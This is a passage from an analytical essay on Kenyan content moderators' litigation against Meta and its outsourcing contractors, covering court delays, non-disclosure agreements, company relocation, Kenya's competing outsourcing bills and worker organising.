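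Justice Nduma Nderi was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026, but the court postponed the rulings without setting a new date, according to AllAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Another 30 former moderators have since sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. That is about 120 million shillings (roughly $930,000) each. In the 2023 case, Majorel's lawyer put the damages sought at one million shillings per moderator.

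The dispute was still unresolved in November 2026, when The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, called for compensation and an investigation of the companies (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). By early December, no judgment had been reported on whether Meta had employed the moderators or owed them anything. A separate High Court case concerns the victims of posts on Facebook (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*) and will not settle these employment claims.

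### Delay and blacklisting

Wako-Ojiwa told Hendrix in 2025 that there had been "magnificent wins" in court but that the cases had dragged on for more than two years. By December 2026, Motaung's case had lasted more than four and a half years. Meta's challenges to jurisdiction caused a good part of the delay, because the appeal judges did not resolve them until 19 months after the first ruling. The court itself caused the postponement in February 2026. Naftali Wambalo, one of the petitioners, said the continued delay compounded the psychological harm.

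A quicker remedy is difficult to design. Ongaya tried to protect the moderators while they waited for a trial, but the appeal judges objected that he had prejudged the case. Majorel's lawyer also told the appeal court that Ongaya's orders had stopped the company from moderating content and forced it to dismiss more than 200 of its own staff. A faster trial would avoid both problems, because the moderators would get a ruling without a judge first having to guess the outcome.

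Wako-Ojiwa also said that many workers had been blacklisted, and that some had gone back to "these abusive companies" because they could find nothing else. The specific allegation in court is that Meta told Majorel not to hire people who had worked for Sama. Majorel replied that it set its own hiring criteria and that the former Sama moderators were not the only qualified people in the region. Ongaya had barred the companies from rejecting qualified applicants for having worked at Sama, but that order stopped applying along with the rest. No court has decided whether a blacklist existed, but the fear of one can still discourage complaints.

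Her last worry was that technology moves faster than the courts, so human content moderation may hardly exist by the time the cases close. As far as reinstatement goes, she is already largely right, since Sama no longer does this work. But compensation does not depend on whether the job survives, and neither does the main legal question, because a ruling on when a client company counts as an employer would matter just as much to people who label data for AI systems.

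### Non-disclosure agreements and the 2026 audit

In the Nation, Wako-Ojiwa called the practice of making moderators sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) "evil". An NDA is a contract to keep certain information secret, and she objects to NDAs that cover the job itself. She wrote that some moderators felt unable to tell their families, or even doctors, what they had seen at work. Outsourcing firms have an ordinary reason to use NDAs, since moderators see users' private posts and clients' internal rules.

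Few outsiders had seen these documents, and some workers had no copy of their own. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, obtained several through the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, normally within a month. The researchers argued that workers in Africa could use the law against Sama, because it has an office in the Netherlands, and against Teleperformance, which absorbed Majorel, because its headquarters are in Paris.

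Five former workers sent requests, three to Teleperformance and two to Sama, and pursued replies from November 2024 to March 2025. Teleperformance made its three former workers use an online form with preset options, and sent one of them a broken link. It eventually gave two of them contract documents. Sama sent fuller files, but one worker's NDA was missing the page with clauses 4 to 11, which Sama sent only after the worker asked again.

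Both Sama NDAs treated information about employees and the company's operations as confidential. Workers had to keep it secret for five years after leaving, and Sama could ask a court for damages and for an order to stop a former worker from speaking. On a literal reading, a moderator who told a union organiser about working hours or performance targets could be in breach. The moderators' request to have their NDAs declared invalid is still undecided, so it is unclear how much of the agreements a Kenyan court would enforce.

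The employment contracts are equally relevant to Wako-Ojiwa's claim about the law. One Teleperformance content moderator had the title of customer representative and was told when hired that the job was translation. Sama's contracts did not describe the tasks. One worker also received a separate description of the work, but it did not use the words "content moderation" or warn of disturbing material. The Employment Act already requires a job description in any written contract for three months or more. If these documents are typical, the companies have not been following an existing rule, and a new statute would do no more good without better enforcement.

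Tighanimine and colleagues acknowledge that five people cannot show what is typical. The workers were also co-authors and members of a moderators' union with a stake in the result, although the wording of the contracts comes from the companies' own files. The method works only against firms with a sufficient connection to Europe. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 also gives people a right of access to their personal data, and would be the more obvious route for workers at a purely Kenyan firm.

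## The outsourcing bills and the fear that companies will leave

In her *60 Minutes* interview, Wako-Ojiwa said that changing the labour law in Kenya alone would not be enough, because when people push for better worker protection, many companies "shut down and they move to a neighboring country". Lesley Stahl suggested that Kenya needs jobs so badly that its government is afraid to complain, and Wako-Ojiwa agreed.

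Kenyan politicians have said much the same in public. According to Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits* (2025), Ruto told a town hall in Nairobi in December 2024 that Sama had planned to move to Uganda "because many of us were giving them trouble". He said a change in the law would stop anyone from taking the company to court again. Nderi (2025) reports in *Tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights* that the Majority Leader, apparently the Senate's Aaron Cheruiyot, confirmed that technology firms had threatened to withdraw their investments unless Parliament passed a bill on outsourcing.

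Wako-Ojiwa is right that the fear exists. It is harder to say whether it is justified, because companies that want a law have an obvious reason to exaggerate the risk that they will leave, and Sama was still in Nairobi more than a year after Ruto spoke.

### Why the work left

Remotasks is a poor example of a company leaving to escape regulation. When it shut down in Kenya in March 2024, Parliament had passed no new protection for its users, who counted as self-employed and had few employment rights to enforce. Its owner, Scale AI, may have wanted to avoid a dispute over missing pay, needed fewer labels, or found cheaper ones elsewhere. Remotasks left even though Kenya regulated it very little, so light regulation does not guarantee that jobs will stay.

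Meta's content moderation fits her account better. Majorel, which had taken over the work from Sama, faced a lawsuit and restrictive court orders in Nairobi. In April 2025, the Guardian reported that Majorel was employing moderators for Meta in Accra, Ghana. The timing suggests that the litigation contributed to the move, though Meta may have had commercial reasons too.

But Kenya had not tightened its law. The moderators were trying to enforce rights they believed they already had. To prevent this kind of departure, a government would have to stop people from using its courts. The move also did not end Meta's legal trouble, since lawyers were soon preparing claims for moderators in Ghana.

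Moderation requires some local knowledge, but a company could still move it out of Kenya. Wako-Ojiwa told Hendrix that young people's language changes so fast that a phrase can mean something else within months, which is why she thinks the work needs people. Some of the moderators in Nairobi had come from other African countries to take the job, so a company could recruit speakers of the same languages for an office in Accra. Drawing boxes around cars requires even less local knowledge.

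Sama made 1,108 workers redundant in April 2026 after losing a Meta contract. No new labour law had taken effect, and the company had stayed in Nairobi through almost four years of litigation. Whether the layoffs support Wako-Ojiwa's argument depends mostly on why Meta ended the contract. They do if Meta sent the work to a country where it expected fewer lawsuits, but if Meta had automated the work or no longer needed it, Kenyan labour law had little to do with the layoffs.

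Of the three cases, only the move to Ghana gives her claim much support, and even that move was probably due to litigation under existing law. Three cases cannot settle the general question, and a list of departures would omit any companies that stayed away from Kenya because they feared its courts.

### Acting together

Wako-Ojiwa's remedy is regional cooperation. Ding warned, in the editorial she signed with Julia Kloiber and Mojez, that technology companies "country hop when conditions become unfavourable" and that African countries must act "in tandem" or all lose out.

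The reasoning is sound but incomplete. If Kenya alone raises its standards, Uganda or Ghana can attract the work by keeping theirs low, so each government has a reason not to act first. A common minimum would remove that reason within Africa, but it would not bind India or the Philippines, the countries Ruto wanted Kenya to resemble as an outsourcing destination. The editors also didn't say who would write the common rules or propose a penalty for countries that undercut them.

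Making client companies liable in their home countries would avoid part of this problem, because they would stay liable wherever they moved the work. But American and European legislators would have to pass those laws, and Kenyan voters cannot remove them.

### Two bills with the same title

Kenya's Parliament has considered two bills called the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024. Kimani Ichung'wah, the National Assembly's majority leader, sponsored one of them, Bill 49, which the parliamentary monitoring group Mzalendo publishes as *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024). It deals with banks' minimum capital, lending, product standards and special economic zones, and its clauses 10 to 12 amend the Central Bank Act. The bill mentions outsourcing only in clause 29, which rewrites a definition in the law on special economic zones and does not affect who counts as a worker's employer.

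The clauses 10 to 12 that workers object to are in Senate Bill 51, which Cheruiyot sponsored. Mzalendo's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024) gives the text as he introduced it:

- Clause 10 would extend the Employment Act's definition of an employee to someone who works "remotely or on-site" in an outsourcing arrangement or an "information technology enabled service".
- Clause 11 would add a section 5A to the Act. An outsourcing firm would have to provide the tools for the job, even if the client owned them, and would "be responsible for any claim" an employee made in relation to the contract of service. It could not defend itself by arguing that somebody else had benefited from the work.
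- Clause 12 would put the wider definition of an employee into the Occupational Safety and Health Act and count remote locations as workplaces.

The two bills are easy to confuse. The Standard's *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*, published in July 2026, described the bill then before the National Assembly as mainly about banking and microfinance. That is true of Bill 49, but the objections the article reported were to the Senate bill. Ichung'wah probably added to the confusion by sponsoring the first bill and then arguing for the second.

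Ruto's promise to Sama may rest on the same mistake. The bill he signed in December 2024 was Bill 49, which does not protect anyone from employment claims. The Senate bill did not have its first reading until March 2025.

### Who would be liable to an injured moderator

Suppose a moderator employed by a Nairobi outsourcing firm develops post-traumatic stress disorder after months of watching killings, and sues both the firm and the client company.

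| Law | Outsourcing firm | Client company |
|---|---|---|
| Before either bill | Liable as her employer if she proves her case | Liable if a court finds that it was also her employer, or owed her a duty on other grounds |
| National Assembly Bill 49 | No change | No change |
| Senate Bill 51, as introduced | Liable, and cannot argue that only the client benefited | No express bar to the claim, but new arguments that the firm alone is responsible |

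The Senate bill's supporters can argue that she would be better off. The outsourcing firm could no longer tell her to pursue a foreign company instead, and no clause takes away her claim against that company. The new definition of an employer still includes an "agent", the word moderators have relied on to connect Meta with Sama. Cheruiyot has said that Kenyan labour laws would still apply in employment disputes, according to The Standard's *Fury erupts over Bill silencing tech workers' rights*.

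Workers fear the opposite result. Once a statute names the outsourcing firm as responsible for "any claim", a client could argue that Parliament meant no one else to be liable. Section 5A would also let a client own the tools while the outsourcing firm remained the employer. Justice Ongaya had found that Meta was the moderators' main employer partly because it owned the software they used.

Either side could use the bill's definition of outsourcing, which is the transfer of an organisation's recurring activities "and decision rights" to another company. A client could cite this to show that it had handed over control. But if the client still wrote the rules and measured its moderators' performance, a moderator's lawyer could reply that it had kept the decision rights, so the arrangement was not outsourcing under the bill and section 5A did not apply. The moderator might also base her case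 on negligence rather than the contract of service, and then section 5A might not matter.

Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, said the bill "grants immunity to tech companies", according to Nation. The bill as introduced contains no such grant, but her concern is reasonable because the president had publicly presented ending lawsuits as the purpose of changing the law. Adding a sentence to state that section 5A does not limit claims against any other company would address most of her concern. If the sponsors only want to make outsourcing firms accountable, they would lose nothing by adding it.

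### Recognition of remote workers

Ichung'wah gave a different reason for clause 10. He told lawmakers that the Employment Act assumed an appointment letter and a physical workplace, which made it hard for companies to hire remote workers, AllAfrica reported in July 2026. This overstates the problem, because the Act already recognises oral contracts and its definition of an employee does not mention an office. For someone with a contract of service, clause 10 would mostly confirm existing rights, though clause 12 would make it clearer that safety law covers people who work from home.

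Someone who labels images for a fee per task has more to gain. Read literally, "a person who performs his duties remotely" in an IT-enabled service might include users of a site such as Remotasks. But an employer would still be someone who had entered into a contract of service, which these workers find hard to prove. Wycliffe Alutalala, who chairs the Africa Tech Workers Movement and has driven for Uber for 11 years, wants clause 10 to reclassify people hired online as employees. He told a radio interviewer that Uber pays nothing into his health insurance or pension.

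Frida Mwangi, who chairs the Kenya Union of Gig Workers, called it "a good bill" in the same interview, but said it does not consider people attached to outsourcing firms and leaves loopholes. Mutemi also agrees that the law needs to cover new kinds of work. The dispute is therefore more about what workers would gain from legislation than about whether to legislate. The only new duties that clauses 10 to 12 place on outsourcing firms are to supply tools and to answer for their own employees' claims. The clauses set no minimum pay and require no psychological care. In a speech recorded by Mzalendo, Senator Osotsi presented them as regulation of a "huge business" that nobody had regulated before.

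The bill partly recognises digital work, one of the reforms Wako-Ojiwa proposed in the Nation, but provides none of the others. Workers announced their opposition to the bill at a press conference at Siasa Place in August 2025. The speakers were Mutemi, Naftali Wambalo and Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers Association, and Wako-Ojiwa may not share their objections.

### The court challenge

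The workers also objected to how the Senate passed the bill. They said they asked for a hearing in March 2025 and submitted four detailed memoranda by April, but that senators adopted none of their recommendations. They also said the bill reached its second reading in May without a committee report. The Senate passed it on 7 August.

The Oversight Lab and 35 other petitioners then went to the High Court, arguing that the Senate had ignored the constitutional requirement of public participation. They blamed intense lobbying by large technology companies and their local outsourcing firms, Nderi reported. The Senate replied that the case was speculative and premature, according to Business Daily's *Dismiss petition on global tech firms immunity*.

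Justice Bahati Mwamuye agreed with the Senate. He held that a bill still before Parliament is not yet a law that a court can review, Lawi (2026) reported that June in *Court declines to halt controversial business laws bill*. The National Assembly could still amend or reject the bill, and the petitioners could present their views there. He did not decide whether the Senate had consulted people properly, so the workers could raise the same complaint again if the bill became law.

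The National Assembly passed the Senate bill on 19 August 2026. A list of bills dated two days later shows that it was to return to the Senate for reconsideration (National Assembly of Kenya, 2026). If the Assembly had changed the text, the Senate would have to accept the changes or negotiate a common version. It is unclear whether clauses 10 to 12 survived unaltered, or what the Senate has done since. As of December 2026, Bill 49 has been law for two years, but the Senate bill may not be in force.

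Under a third proposal, the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2025, a lack of registration in Kenya would not by itself prevent a foreign company from suing or being sued there. Lawi (2025), in *Foreign companies without local presence to sue, be sued in Kenya*, reports that a foreign publishing platform closed its Kenyan operations in early 2024 and left Joan Wamboi, a Nairobi writer, with unpaid invoices. Her lawyer said that she could not recover the money because the company was not registered in Kenya. The bill could help people like Wamboi, but a moderator would still have to prove that the client was her employer.

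### The outsourcing policy and conditions for investors

Besides the bills, the government drafted a national policy on business process outsourcing. In June 2025, while the draft was open for public comment, Wako-Ojiwa told Hendrix that it "still appears to lean toward business" rather than towards workers and their rights. But she also said that one could see the government trying to understand the sector. It is unclear whether the government has adopted the draft.

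When Hendrix asked what future she was working towards, she answered "worker-centered" and said businesses should listen to the people who have done this work because they understand it. The workers say the Senate ignored their four memoranda. A seat on the body that drafts a policy would be more useful to them than an invitation to comment, because they could object to a clause before ministers and companies had agreed on it.

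Kenya could also set labour conditions for companies that want to invest. The Senate bill contains a suitable mechanism, although its sponsor designed it for another purpose. Every foreign direct investor would have to register, and the investment authority would issue a certificate only if the investment was lawful and beneficial to Kenya. To judge the benefit, officials would have to consider jobs, skills or technology, and tax revenue, and could also consider factors such as foreign exchange and the use of local materials. The list does not include pay, safety or job security, although officials could consider them under a catch-all for other benefits.

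This comes close to putting into law what Wako-Ojiwa complains about, because officials would have to consider how many jobs an investor creates but not how good they are. Adding decent work to the criteria would be simple. The change would cover an outsourcing firm that opened an office in Nairobi, but probably not a client in California that only bought services from such a firm, since buying services is not normally a direct investment. Conditions of entry would therefore need to be combined with some form of client liability.

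### Worker organising

Wako-Ojiwa puts more hope in workers than in officials. She told Hendrix about a branch for moderators and other digital workers at COWU, a communications union linked to the national trade union organisation COTU. She also mentioned the Data Labelers Association and the Kenya Union of Gig Workers, which was still forming in 2025. According to Ding, moderators voted in May 2023 to form their own African union and were still formalising it in 2024.

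The Africa Tech Workers Movement brings these groups together with drivers, couriers and freelancers. Wako-Ojiwa described it as workers from all sectors who want to explain to the public and legislators why the Employment Act needs to change. Siasa Place and The Oversight Lab support it, but she said the workers themselves lead it.

Such a broad alliance can put more pressure on Parliament, but its members do not all need the same reform. An Uber driver wants to become an employee, while a moderator at an outsourcing firm already is one and needs a way to hold the client company responsible. A bill could help one without helping the other, which may be why the movement's criticisms of clauses 10 to 12 cover so many different problems.

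The movement is also contacting workers in other African countries to find out where the companies operate and whom they employ. This may be the most practical part of the regional response to companies relocating, because it doesn't depend on governments agreeing. Moderators in Accra who know what happened in Nairobi can ask for a copy of their contract and proper psychological care before they start work.
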